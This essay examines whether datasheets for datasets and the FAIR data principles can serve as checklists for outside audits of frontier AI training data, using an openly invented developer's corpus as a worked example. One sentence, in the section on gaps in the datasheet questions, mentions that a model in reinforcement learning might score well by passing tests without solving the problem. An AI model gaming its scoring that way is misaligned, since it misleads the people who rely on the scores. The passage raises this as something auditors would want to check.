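# Datasheets and the FAIR Principles as Checklists for Outside Audits of Frontier AI Training Data

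## What datasheets and the FAIR principles ask, and what an outside audit needs

A datasheet for a dataset is a set of written answers about where the data came from, what it contains and how people should use it. Machine learning researchers wrote the questions. The FAIR principles are fifteen guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A broad group of scientists, publishers and funders, many from the life sciences, wrote them. Both groups wanted to help people who meant to use a dataset they had found or hoped to find.

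Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, withhold most of their training data for commercial, legal or privacy reasons. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of what they trained on, and an outsider who wants to check such a summary needs a list of things to ask about. Datasheets and FAIR are two well-known lists. Whether they suit an outside audit depends on what they cover and what the audit requires.

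### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets published for electronic components. A capacitor's datasheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and an engineer reads it before putting the capacitor into a circuit. Gebru and colleagues worried that a team that picked a dataset without knowing its make-up might build a model that failed in use or reproduced social biases in the data. In hiring or criminal justice, the consequences can be severe.

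"Datasheets for Datasets" first circulated as a draft in March 2018, and its questions were refined over roughly two years. The resulting list has fifty questions in seven groups, which follow a dataset from the decision to make it through to its upkeep. Each group ends with an invitation to add other comments.

| Group | Questions | A sample question, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did the creators make the dataset? |
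| Composition | 15 | Does the dataset hold every possible item, or a sample from a larger set? |
| Collection process | 11 | Did the people concerned consent to the collection and use of their data? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the creators keep the raw data as well as the processed version? |
| Uses | 5 | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | 6 | Will anyone outside the organisation receive the dataset? |
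| Maintenance | 7 | Who will host and look after the dataset? |

Just over half of the questions concern composition and collection. Nine apply only if the data relate to people, but Gebru and colleagues recommend reading that condition broadly, so that any text people wrote counts. All nine would therefore apply to a language model's training data.

"Datasheets for Datasets" first tried its questions on two public datasets, one of photographs for testing face recognition and one of film reviews, and then on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, which is a warning to auditors about how respondents behave when nobody can compel them to answer. The final version spreads those questions among the other sections. Lawyers advised against asking outright whether a dataset complied with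 regulations, so it instead asks for facts from which a reader might work out the answer. This probably suits an auditor, who can test a fact more easily than a company's opinion of its own legality.

Gebru and colleagues wrote for two groups of readers. They wanted dataset creators to reflect on what they were doing, which is why they opposed automating the process, and they wanted dataset users to have enough information to choose well. They added that policy makers, consumer advocates, investigative journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains might also find datasheets valuable, but they did not list auditors. They describe the questions as "not intended to be prescriptive" and tell creators to skip any that do not apply. They also say that some questions are less relevant to product teams building internal datasets for proprietary models, which are the teams that an audit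 of frontier training data would concern. In a draft of January 2020, they wrote that they did not intend the questions to serve as a checklist or a datasheet to serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

A regulator could still turn the questions into a checklist, but would have to find whatever they leave out somewhere else. The comparison with electronics makes the omission easy to miss, because an engineer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor on a bench, using tests that bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission have standardised. The 2020 draft also compares datasheets with practice in medicine, where an ethics board and the US Food and Drug Administration must review evidence about a drug before a clinical trial begins. Datasheets took their form from electronics, but medicine is a much closer model for an audit because it has an outside examiner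 who is entitled to see the evidence.

"Datasheets for Datasets" includes a sample datasheet for a collection of film reviews that other researchers had gathered. The collection was chosen largely because its documentation was exemplary, but some answers in the datasheet are still marked as unknown. Outsiders working from published documents could not answer every question, even about a public dataset whose creators had nothing to hide.

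A datasheet also describes only one dataset, whereas a frontier model draws on many. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, point out that datasheets mainly serve people who build with a particular dataset, and that a wider audience wanting to know which datasets went into an AI system needs a document about the model or the system. Even if a developer published flawless datasheets for ten datasets, readers could not tell from them whether it had used others.

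### The FAIR principles

The FAIR principles grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden and were meant more to reduce wasted labour than to prevent misuse. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical biologist who has measured how a pathogen processes its genes and wants comparable results from other laboratories. The biologist has to find out where those laboratories might have published their data, whether a search can filter by species and tissue, whether the files can be combined with the biologist's own, and whether the licence allows it. This often takes weeks or months of specialist work, which the paper attributes to careless publishing rather than a lack of technology.

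Their remedy relies on metadata, which is information about a dataset, such as its source, size, licence and version, as distinct from the data. The fifteen items fall under four headings:

- **Findable.** Data and metadata have a globally unique and permanent identifier (F1); rich metadata describe the data (F2) and include the data's identifier (F3); a searchable index lists both (F4).
- **Accessible.** Anyone with the identifier can retrieve data and metadata through a standard communications protocol (A1), which is open and free to implement (A1.1) and allows for checks on who is asking and what they may see (A1.2). The metadata stay available after the data have gone (A2).
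- **Interoperable.** Data and metadata use a formal, shared language (I1) and vocabularies that themselves follow FAIR (I2), and their links to other data state what the relationship is (I3).
- **Reusable.** Data and metadata have many accurate and relevant attributes (R1), a clear licence (R1.1), detailed provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from and what happened to them (R1.2), and a form that meets the standards of the field (R1.3).

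FAIR differs from most earlier efforts in its emphasis on machines. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a computer program that encounters an unfamiliar dataset to be able to identify its type, determine whether it is useful for the task, check whether the licence and any consent conditions permit that use, and act accordingly. A prose description on a company's website, even a candid one, does little to help such a program. Machine-readable documentation would also help an auditor who had to compare hundreds of datasets across several developers, so this part of FAIR transfers quite well to audits.

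FAIR's permissiveness transfers less well to outside audits. Wilkinson and colleagues state that the principles are neither a standard nor a specification, and that data holders may adopt them in any combination and by degrees. A year later, several of the same authors repeated the point in *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR* (Mons, Neylon and colleagues, 2017). They distinguish standards, which prescribe, from guidelines, which permit, and class FAIR as guidelines.

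The word "accessible" causes more confusion than any other part of FAIR because it does not mean open. According to *A1.2*, a guidance page from GO FAIR, an initiative that promotes the principles, a data holder has to give the exact conditions under which others can reach the data, and even heavily protected private data can qualify. The page lists the telephone as an example of a suitable protocol, so a number to call for permission may be enough. Mons and colleagues accept privacy, national security and competitiveness as legitimate reasons for keeping data from the public, and they leave it wholly to the owner to decide how available the data are and whether to advertise them at all. They do say that maximal FAIRness implies making the data available to others on well-defined terms. But a frontier developer could publish careful metadata, announce that nobody outside the company may see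 the data, and still reasonably claim to be partly FAIR, though how that claim would fare under formal FAIR scoring is a separate matter. The more basic problem for an auditor is that FAIR requires developers to state the conditions for access but does not require them to grant it to anyone.

### What an audit is

In an audit, an examiner who is independent of the party being examined compares evidence of what is the case with a criterion for what ought to be the case. The examiner then reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. In a financial audit, for example, an outside firm checks evidence such as ledgers and bank confirmations against a set of accounting rules, and investors read its opinion.

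*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI companies. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. Training data are not the paper's main subject, but the proposed access extends to training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, and much of the design also suits an audit of training data. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the company and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit and industry jobs, and companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. The auditor could publish a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full one. Secrecy therefore does not by itself rule out an audit, since financial auditors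 routinely read confidential papers.

Audits also differ in how much they can establish, and Brundage and colleagues sort them into four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies at the lower levels, but could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and that the best existing practice reached only the lowest level.

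In this model, a datasheet's questions can help supply the criterion once somebody with authority has decided which answers are compulsory and how exact they must be. The developer's answers are the claims being examined, so they cannot also be the evidence for those claims. FAIR metadata have the same limitation, because an identifier and a provenance record make the evidence much easier to locate, but the developer wrote the record. Both documents can contribute to the criterion and help organise the evidence, but a law or a contract has to provide the independent examiner and the examiner's right to inspect that evidence.

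An auditor of a disclosure may be trying to answer any of three questions, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on a web crawl, a licensed news archive and some synthetic text.

A developer's disclosure can be accurate but still incomplete, for example if it omits a collection of scanned books that the developer also used. Anyone can see whether the form has been filled in, but to check that it lists every dataset, an auditor needs an independent inventory to compare it with, such as storage records or the logs of training runs.

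An auditor needs to check whether the developer's claims are true. Suppose the developer also says that it removed medical records from the web crawl. An auditor can test that claim by searching the crawl, or at least a well-chosen sample of it, for medical records, even if the developer has not listed all its other datasets.

A complete and accurate list of sources may still omit information that matters, such as whether anyone consented or how heavily each source was weighted in training. What matters also depends on who is asking. A novelist wants to know whether a particular book is in the data, while a privacy regulator cares about personal information. A researcher who tests models needs to know whether the test questions were in the training set, because a model that has already seen them will score too well.

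Anyone can judge coverage by reading the blank form and arguing about what it should include, with no access to the company. Judging completeness and truth requires evidence, either from inside the company or from the behaviour of the finished model. The datasheet questions are most useful for coverage, since Gebru and colleagues spent two years working out what people need to know about a dataset. Their usefulness there doesn't settle how many of the answers an outsider could check.

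### What goes into a frontier model

Datasheets and the FAIR principles were written mostly for datasets that a research group had made, finished and published. The training data of a frontier model rarely fit that description. OpenAI describes the data behind GPT-5.6 as a mixture of publicly available information from the internet, information accessed through partnerships with other organisations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic says it trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one underlying model, on public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

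Much of the text usually comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. In the summary of training content that EU law requires for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports crawling text and images from most forms of publicly available online data between March 2024 and July 2026. Licensed works come through contracts with publishers and other rightsholders, though the boundaries of this category are not sharp. When asked on the corresponding form for GPT-6 Astra whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships which may include access to non-public content such as archives.

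User data consist of what people type into or upload to a company's products, along with their ratings of the replies. Synthetic data are the output of other models. Their provenance is harder to document, because a full account would have to trace the text back through the model that wrote it to that model's training data.

Tasks for reinforcement learning fit the idea of a dataset least well. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise. A program or a person scores the attempt, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer starts with a set of tasks and a way to score them, but the model learns largely from the text of its own attempts, which does not exist until training is under way. The question of how many items the dataset contains may therefore have no useful answer. How the scoring works could matter a great deal, but no group of datasheet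 questions addresses it directly.

The mix also changes during development. Developers commonly begin with a very large and varied body of text, move to smaller and more carefully chosen material, and finish with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. They also drop and add sources, tighten filters and change how often each source is used in training. A dataset may be stored but never used, or used several times. "The training data" of a frontier model therefore means a series of versions, and a disclosure is hard to call true or false if it doesn't specify which version it describes. Gebru and colleagues partly anticipated this. They recommended a new datasheet for each updated version of a dataset, and acknowledged that data which change very frequently would need different questions and a different workflow. The same problem affects the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and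 colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want every finding to be accompanied by the conditions under which it holds.

### The main positions

Under the most modest proposal, compulsory documentation is a workable start. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, makes this case in *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a statement to an American advisory committee. It argues that the law should require developers to list at least the datasets behind a system, with their sizes and purposes, and the sources of those datasets, with the conditions under which the developer obtained them. The company concedes that such a list would not secure accountability alone, but maintains that other forms of regulation cannot work without it.

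Others hold that nobody can enforce a duty to document data without access to the data itself. Brundage and colleagues make the main argument for this view. They write that public information is rarely detailed enough to support meaningful assurance, and that an independent examiner has to see what the public cannot.

Another criticism is that inventories document the wrong thing. On this view, readers can't learn much from a catalogue of trillions of words, but a developer's reasons for including one source and rejecting another show whether it foresaw the risks and what it did about them.

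Developers object that the choice and proportions of data are among their most valuable trade secrets, and that a rival could use a disclosure to copy what took them years to learn. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in their 2020 draft that a datasheet might accidentally reveal proprietary information. Hugging Face answers that listing only datasets and sources does not reveal secrets about technical methods and hardware.

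The most ambitious position is that technical proof can replace disclosure. A developer would publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties the developer to a file's exact contents without revealing them. The developer would later prove particular facts about the file to an auditor who never reads it.

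## Datasheet questions read as audit criteria

For each question on a disclosure form, an auditor needs to know what evidence would show that the answer is wrong. Gebru and colleagues did not write the datasheet questions with this in mind, but applying them to a concrete corpus shows which ones an auditor could use. The corpus below, its developer Larkfield, and all the figures are invented.

| Source | Items | Words |
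|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 8 billion pages | 4 trillion |
| Licensed news archive | 20 million articles | 10 billion |
| Users' conversations with Larkfield's chatbot | 200 million conversations | 100 billion |
| Synthetic text from an older Larkfield model | 1 billion passages | 500 billion |
| Programming tasks for reinforcement learning, written by contractors | 400,000 tasks | No fixed number |

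If Larkfield filled in a single datasheet for the whole corpus, many of the answers would be useless. The answer to whether people consented to the use of their data, for example, differs between chatbot users, who accepted terms of service, and people whose web pages a crawler copied. Hugging Face recommends documenting which sources went into which dataset. Larkfield would therefore answer every question separately for its five sources and record which stage of training used each source.

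### Where an auditor could check the answers

The next table paraphrases eleven datasheet questions and gives the main thing an auditor would need in order to check Larkfield's answer to each. Some questions could go in more than one category.

| Question | What a check requires | In Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| Will the developer update the dataset, and how often? | The document alone | See whether the plan gives an interval and names someone responsible |
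| How many items are there? | The data | Count the pages, after agreeing on what a page is |
| Is information missing from individual items? | The data | Compare archived articles with the publisher's originals |
| Is any of the content confidential? | The data | Search the crawl and the conversations for medical and legal records |
| Did the developer clean or filter the data? | The data | Run the filter again on the raw pages and compare the results |
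| Did the developer keep the raw data? | The data | Open the stored files |
| How did the developer acquire the data? | Contracts and process records | Read the crawler's logs and the news licence |
| Did people consent? | Contracts and process records | Find the terms that users saw on the day they signed up |
| Who collected the data, and how did the developer pay them? | Contracts and process records | Match contractors' agreements with payments |
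| Is the dataset a representative sample of something larger? | Judgement, with no right answer | Decide which population the crawl should represent |
| Might any of the content offend people or cause anxiety? | Judgement, with no right answer | Decide whose reaction counts |

An auditor can answer only one of the eleven questions, the one about updates, from the document alone. Even there, the auditor can confirm only that Larkfield has made a promise specific enough to check, and has to wait for the next version to see whether Larkfield keeps it.

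An auditor can check the number of items only if the form defines an item. A crawler may save the same page in March and again in June, and Larkfield might count two pages where an auditor counts one. Without a definition, Larkfield could report 8 billion pages and the auditor 5 billion, and neither figure would be false.

The question about missing information has a loophole, because Gebru and colleagues exclude information that someone removed intentionally. They add that redacted text might count, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. If Larkfield stripped the bylines and copyright notices from the news archive, it could truthfully answer that nothing was missing. The deletion belongs under the question about cleaning, which calls for a description but sets no minimum level of detail, so "We removed boilerplate" would satisfy it.

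An auditor can test a claim about filtering most directly if Larkfield kept the unfiltered data. The datasheet also includes a question about limits on how long the creators may retain data about people, and for the chatbot conversations, such limits conflict with keeping the unfiltered data. If Larkfield had promised to delete users' conversations after two years, an auditor who came in the third year would have nothing to run the filter on. The auditor would have to rely on logs, or on someone having examined the conversations earlier.

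Even a complete copy of the data would not answer questions about acquisition, consent and pay. For example, a licensed article looks the same as one copied without permission. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented or whether the developer reported workers' pay accurately. They suggest that the push to check such claims may have to come from consumers, data workers or vendors who know that a statement is wrong.

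An auditor cannot mark the answers to the two questions of judgement right or wrong. A crawl might, for example, represent the web fairly well but the world's population very badly. But the auditor can require Larkfield to name the population it had in mind and the method it used to flag offensive pages, and then check whether it applied that method throughout.

### Rewriting a question as a criterion

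Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset contains anything that "might be considered confidential", and mention doctor–patient confidentiality as an example. Larkfield could reply that it had taken reasonable steps to remove medical records from the web crawl. It's hard to imagine what evidence would show that answer to be false. An enforceable version might read:

> In the version of the web crawl that Larkfield used for its final training run, fewer than one page in 10,000 contains a medical record that identifies a patient. The auditor draws 30,000 pages at random from that version, and trained reviewers find no such record. Larkfield supplies the filter's code and a log of the pages it removed. The head of data engineering signs the claim, and the auditor signs the test result.

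The threshold determines the sample size. If exactly one page in 10,000 contained such a record, the chance of finding none in 30,000 random pages would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5 per cent. Finding none is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Reading the sample at a minute a page would take 500 hours, and a limit of one page in 100,000 would require ten times the reading.

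People can still disagree about the criterion's threshold and its definition of a medical record. In a crawl of 8 billion pages, a rate just under one in 10,000 could mean nearly 800,000 medical records, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Reviewers also need to know whether to count a blog post in which a patient describes their own diagnosis. A regulator can settle both questions in advance.

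The signature is also new. The datasheet includes questions about who created the dataset and how to contact its owner, but it does not require anyone to vouch for the answers. A named signatory gives a regulator someone to question. Different people would have to sign for different sources in Larkfield's corpus, since the engineer who ran the crawler has probably never seen the news contract.

*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published 18 metrics of data quality, each with a formula, covering areas including completeness, duplication, fairness and privacy. The researchers who developed the metrics tested them on a US census dataset used to train models to predict income. The dataset labelled about 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women as high earners, a gap that the ETSI report treats as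 a warning sign of bias. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals.

These metrics would be harder to apply to Larkfield's corpus. Web pages lack the census file's columns for sex and income, so Larkfield would have to infer such attributes before it could calculate the metrics. The formulas also require the data itself, so they are of little use to an outsider who has only the document.

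### The least disclosure that would serve each goal

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information might inform. Shen and colleagues work through a similar question for training data in particular. They distinguish five levels of disclosure, two of documentation and three of access:

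- Level 1a is information about the dataset, such as its size, its sources, how the developer processed it, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.
- Level 1b is information about the supply chain, including consent, licences, vendors, contracts and the pay of data workers.
- Level 2a is membership access. Someone submits a document and receives a yes or no answer about whether it is in the training data.
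- Level 2b is access to part of the data, for example samples from each stage of training or the prompts that produced synthetic text.
- Level 2c is access to the entire dataset behind one or more parts of the model's development.

A higher-numbered access level does not always include everything the lower ones offer. Shen and colleagues note that full access would also provide what levels such as 1a, 2a and 2b offer, but level 1b is not among their examples. An auditor could read all 4.6 trillion words of Larkfield's text without learning what the contractors earned, so an audit that covered consent and pay would need the company's files as well as its data.

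Shen and colleagues then match each of fourteen policy goals to the least disclosure that would serve it, and consider how anyone could verify that disclosure. Seven of the fourteen goals show the pattern.

| Goal | Least disclosure | Prospects for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | 1a | Users lack the tools for a comprehensive test |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | 2a | Users can see whether the model reveals it, but cannot rule out its use |
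| Make sure that the data are representative | 2b or 2c | None listed |
| Assure copyright holders that their work has protection | 2a | Checking the yes or no answers requires the training data |
| Comply with copyright and licensing law | 1b | Regulators may have to rely on complaints from owners |
| Make sure that training data and test questions do not overlap | 1a | The model's behaviour might reveal significant omissions |
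| Choose a product whose data workers received fair pay | 1b | Consumers currently have no way to check |

Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between a law's stated goals and the disclosures it requires the "specification gap". California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. That may help someone who wants to avoid all products trained on such data, but not someone who wants to know whether a developer used their own medical history. Finding that out takes a membership query, and they found no current policy that required developers to answer one. A statement that the corpus contains copyrighted material is also too vague to help a particular novelist.

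Documentation is the minimum access needed for ten of the fourteen goals, but in most of these cases it serves the goal only if it is true. The verification column gives much less support to checklists. A shopper comparing two chatbots might settle for a statement at level 1a, but an auditor asked to confirm that statement would usually need the data, the filtering code or the contracts. The table therefore probably understates how much access an audit would require.

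If Larkfield runs a membership query itself, a "no" is still an unverified claim by Larkfield. The answer also depends on what counts as a match. An exact search for a passage may miss a copy with typing errors, a paraphrase or a translation, all of which the person asking would want to know about.

Shen and colleagues point out that completeness is very difficult to verify even with access to the disclosed data, because the examiner has to know which undisclosed data to test for. They recommend that lawmakers avoid requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, unless the lawmakers also create a way to verify them. To follow that advice strictly, California would have had to appoint an examiner or shorten its list of required disclosures.

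### What the questions leave out

Datasheet questions mainly cover what a dataset contains and how its creators made it. But some of the most important facts about a frontier model concern how the developer used the data, such as the proportions of the training mix. Excluding the programming tasks, the news archive makes up about 0.2 per cent of the words in Larkfield's corpus. If Larkfield trained on the archive ten times and on everything else once, the archive would make up about 2 per cent of the words the model processed. The archive's datasheet would be the same whether Larkfield trained on it once or ten times.

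A developer can also give some examples more weight in the training algorithm. Shen and colleagues note that no transparency requirement covers this, and that a developer could use it to compensate for a dataset that underrepresents some groups. They conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. An auditor would therefore want the example weights for every stage of training as well as a description of each source.

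*Datasheets for Datasets* also doesn't ask about overlap with test sets. It asks about recommended splits between training and test data, but that question concerns how to divide a single dataset. Larkfield's crawler may have picked up a web page containing questions and answers from someone else's benchmark. To judge whether the model's test scores are meaningful, an auditor would need to know which benchmarks Larkfield searched for, how it searched, how many matches it found and what it did with them.

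Text from other models can enter the corpus in two ways. Larkfield generated a billion synthetic passages, and its web crawl also contains an unknown number of pages that people wrote with chatbots. The datasheet has no direct question about either. If Larkfield had trained on a competitor's output, it might have had to mention this under the question about third-party restrictions on the data. As Shen and colleagues note, OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, although the same terms give users ownership of the output and such restrictions may not survive a legal challenge. An auditor would want to know which model produced the text, when, and from what prompts.

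For the programming tasks, the closest datasheet question asks whether each item has a label or target, and Larkfield could reply that a program scores every attempt. The auditor would have to read that program, because a model might earn high scores by passing the tests without solving the problem. Knowing how many attempts the model made at each task and whether any tasks closely resemble a public benchmark would also help. The five disclosure levels don't settle what a developer should reveal here. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat datasets as static, although data that a model generates while working on a problem increasingly shape what it can do.

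Hazardous technical content is perhaps the most surprising gap for anyone concerned with AI safety. An auditor might want to know how much material relevant to biological or chemical weapons a corpus contained and whether the developer filtered it out. The datasheet question about offensive, insulting or threatening content would not cover a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus. The question about export controls is more relevant because it would apply to a controlled document, but export rules often exempt published research, the kind of material web crawlers tend to find.

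Datasheets also give little attention to security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) acknowledges that some of their questions are relevant, such as those about sensitive data and outside access, but notes that the maintenance questions do not deal specifically with a dataset's security. An auditor would want to know who at Larkfield could alter the stored files, and whether anyone would notice the change.

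### Asking why the data are there

A longer list of questions would not satisfy every critic. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why the developer chose those contents or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all operate their own web crawlers, and outsiders do not know how these crawlers discover new pages or decide which to collect first. Existing research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Larkfield could accurately report 8 billion pages without revealing whether its crawler had this bias.

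Orr also objects that documentation tends to reconstruct the work afterwards. Developers make many decisions by trial and error, but the finished account presents them as an orderly sequence that could not have gone differently. In an earlier study of dataset creators, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgements and trade-offs, made under technical and organisational constraints.

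The datasheet's first group of questions, on motivation, covers why the dataset was created, who created it and who funded it. For the web crawl, Larkfield could honestly answer that it created and paid for the dataset itself, to train a general-purpose model. The questions work well for a university dataset with a narrow purpose and a research grant, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from Larkfield's answers.

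Other parts of the datasheet do better, because Gebru and colleagues ask creators to explain why a sample is unrepresentative, why information is missing and why they recommend a particular split. They also want creators to read most of the questions before collecting any data, and to change course if the questions expose a problem. A team that kept dated answers as it worked would preserve some of the reasoning that Orr wants to see, which a team writing a summary for a regulator after finishing the model would not. The objection is therefore stronger against the summaries that laws require than against datasheets used as Gebru and colleagues intended. Even so, Gebru and colleagues do not ask which sources the developer rejected, or whether anyone on the team objected.

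A developer's reasons for choosing data are also harder to audit than the data's contents. If Larkfield says that it chose certain pages for their quality, an auditor has little chance of disproving it. Better evidence would be records from the time of the decision, such as the crawler's ranking rules, meeting minutes, or the results of small training runs with and without a source. Developers may not have such records. The British data institute ODI cites an older *Washington Post* investigation, which concluded that many companies did not document the contents of their training data, even internally, for fear of what they might find. Lawmakers may have to require developers to keep records before requiring them to disclose any.

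How much Larkfield's reasons matter depends on the purpose of the audit. A novelist who finds her book in the crawl has a complaint whatever those reasons were. But a regulator deciding whether Larkfield ignored a known danger needs to know them, and an inventory doesn't include them.

### Scoring the documentation

Free-text answers are hard to compare, even when developers write them in good faith. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 papers on dataset documentation tools, found that the tools' creators often shared the aims of transparency and accountability but had very different ideas of what productive documentation involves. They also tended to offer overly general tools based on their own needs.

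*TEDI* (Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators; Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) tries to make existing documents comparable by scoring them. Most of its 143 narrow questions begin "Does the document mention", and a scorer can answer only not applicable, no, yes, or yes with evidence or justification. Gebru and colleagues cover workers' pay in part of one question, while *TEDI* has seven questions on it, including whether workers are paid for training time and whether they must earn a minimum amount before they can withdraw money. Another seven concern harmful content, such as its proportion in the dataset and how uncertain that estimate is. These could also cover hazardous technical material if the developer classed it as harmful.

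Suppose Larkfield's documentation mentions that chatbot users voluntarily consented to the use of their conversations. It would score "yes" on that indicator, or "yes with evidence or justification" if it also reproduced the message that users saw. An auditor would have to judge whether the message gave users a real choice, because Hutiri and colleagues leave that judgement outside TEDI. A "no" means only that the document lacks the information, so it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

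Hutiri and colleagues applied the framework to the documentation of 114 datasets that included human voices, such as speech recordings and videos. A dataset received credit for a whole category if its documentation satisfied any one of the category's indicators, of which consent has nine. Even with this generous scoring, ownership, licensing and attribution was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets addressed. Documentation for scraped datasets, and for those derived from earlier datasets, mostly left out privacy and consent. Scraping was also the main collection method for datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings.

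That result is discouraging for audits of frontier models, because these models rely heavily on web crawls. The sample consisted largely of datasets that researchers use and cite, and their creators presumably had less reason for secrecy than a company guarding a commercial model. TEDI would still help an auditor with limited time find where a developer has offered no evidence. It would not help with a developer that lied convincingly, because Larkfield could earn the top mark for a consent notice it had never shown to anyone.

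## FAIR scores applied to closed data

Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles without a way to measure whether a dataset meets them. Others have since built tools for this, and a single score would appeal to a regulator with hundreds of datasets to compare. Candela, Mangione and Pavone (2024) examined 20 of these tools in *The FAIR Assessment Conundrum*. Seven rely on a person to answer questions about the dataset, eleven test it automatically, and two combine the methods.

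### How an assessment works

In a manual assessment, someone reads a dataset's documentation and works through a fixed list. The Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, has one such list of 41 indicators, each ranked as essential, important or useful. *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles* describes how two specialists in medical informatics applied these indicators to records from a hospital emergency department. They worked separately, scored each indicator one for a pass or zero for a fail, and recorded their reasons. Other questionnaires are much looser. The Australian Research Data Commons has one that returns a partly coloured green bar and no number, according to *FAIR-Checker*.

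The assessors are often the people who made the dataset. In *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset*, two of the authors scored their own dataset on infections in a Chinese hospital and judged that it fully met 13 of 15 indicators and partly met the other two. They then ran an automated tool, F-UJI, which scored the dataset at 80 per cent and flagged a problem with one of the two partly met indicators.

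Devaraju and Huber (2021), in *An automated solution for measuring the progress toward FAIR research data*, explain how F-UJI reaches a score:

1. The user enters the dataset's identifier, such as a DOI, the type of permanent identifier that journals give to articles. F-UJI checks its form and follows it to a landing page, the web page that describes the dataset.
2. F-UJI collects metadata from the page, from any metadata files that the page links to, and from the service that issued the identifier.
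3. It runs one or more tests for each metric. For the licence metric, it looks for an entry in the licence field and compares it with a public list of standard licences.
4. If it can download the data, it compares the stated file format and size with the actual file.
5. It adds up the points and reports them as a share of the maximum.

Devaraju and Huber defined 17 metrics but left the one for principle A2 out of the F-UJI program. A2 says that metadata should outlive the data, which nobody can test while the dataset still exists. The maximum score has changed between versions of F-UJI. It was 26 points for the hospital dataset but 22 in *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles*, where every dataset was guaranteed at least one point because it had a web address.

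Automation makes large surveys possible. *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?* (2026) ran F-UJI on datasets cited in research articles, and needed only one assessment per dataset however many articles cited it. Repositories can also raise their scores quickly. Devaraju and Huber tested 500 items from each of five repositories, discussed the results with the repositories, and tested again after they had improved their metadata and services. Accessibility scored worst in the first round, when it depended only on whether the metadata stated who could have access and on what conditions. Three of the five repositories then added that statement, and 60 per cent of all the items received full marks for accessibility. This is a good result for a repository that wants to help its users, but an auditor would notice that the marks rose because the repositories stated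 their access conditions, whether or not anyone gained access.

### Different tools, different scores

Chen and Pai (2026), in *AgentFAIR*, ran five tools on 50 geographical datasets and converted the results to a 0–100 scale. The standard deviation of the scores for a single dataset averaged 15 points and reached 30.3. One dataset received 7.7 from F-UJI, 16.7 from FAIRshake, 22.7 from FAIR-enough, 53.8 from AgentFAIR and 83.3 from FAIR-Checker. Chen and Pai caution that the tools measure somewhat different things, so the comparison cannot show which tool is right.

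Some of the lowest scores probably had little to do with the datasets. F-UJI gave 11.5 or less to ten of the 50 datasets, mostly in two repositories, and Chen and Pai suspect that its method of looking up identifiers failed there. FAIR-enough returned no score for 18. A regulator who fined companies for low scores would first need to rule out this kind of failure.

Other studies have also found that FAIR assessment tools score the same data differently. *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems* compared three tools on three collections of linked facts about COVID-19. The results matched only about two-thirds of the time on the accessibility criteria that at least two of the tools shared. The three tools gave one collection accessibility scores of 1, 0.4 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun, Emonet and Dumontier (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of automated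 FAIRness Evaluation Tools*, also found significant differences between three tools on three public datasets. *FAIR Assessment Tools*, a report written after several tool developers had met to find a common approach, attributes such differences partly to conflicting ideas about what FAIR is for.

Candela and colleagues found that 345 (29 per cent) of the 1,180 metrics in the 20 tools they studied measured something other than what their designers said they measured. Deciding which principle a metric tests takes judgement, however. They also describe an earlier, more favourable comparison, in which five tools broadly agreed on the overall standard of a set of data resources and their scores reflected how well curators had maintained the resources.

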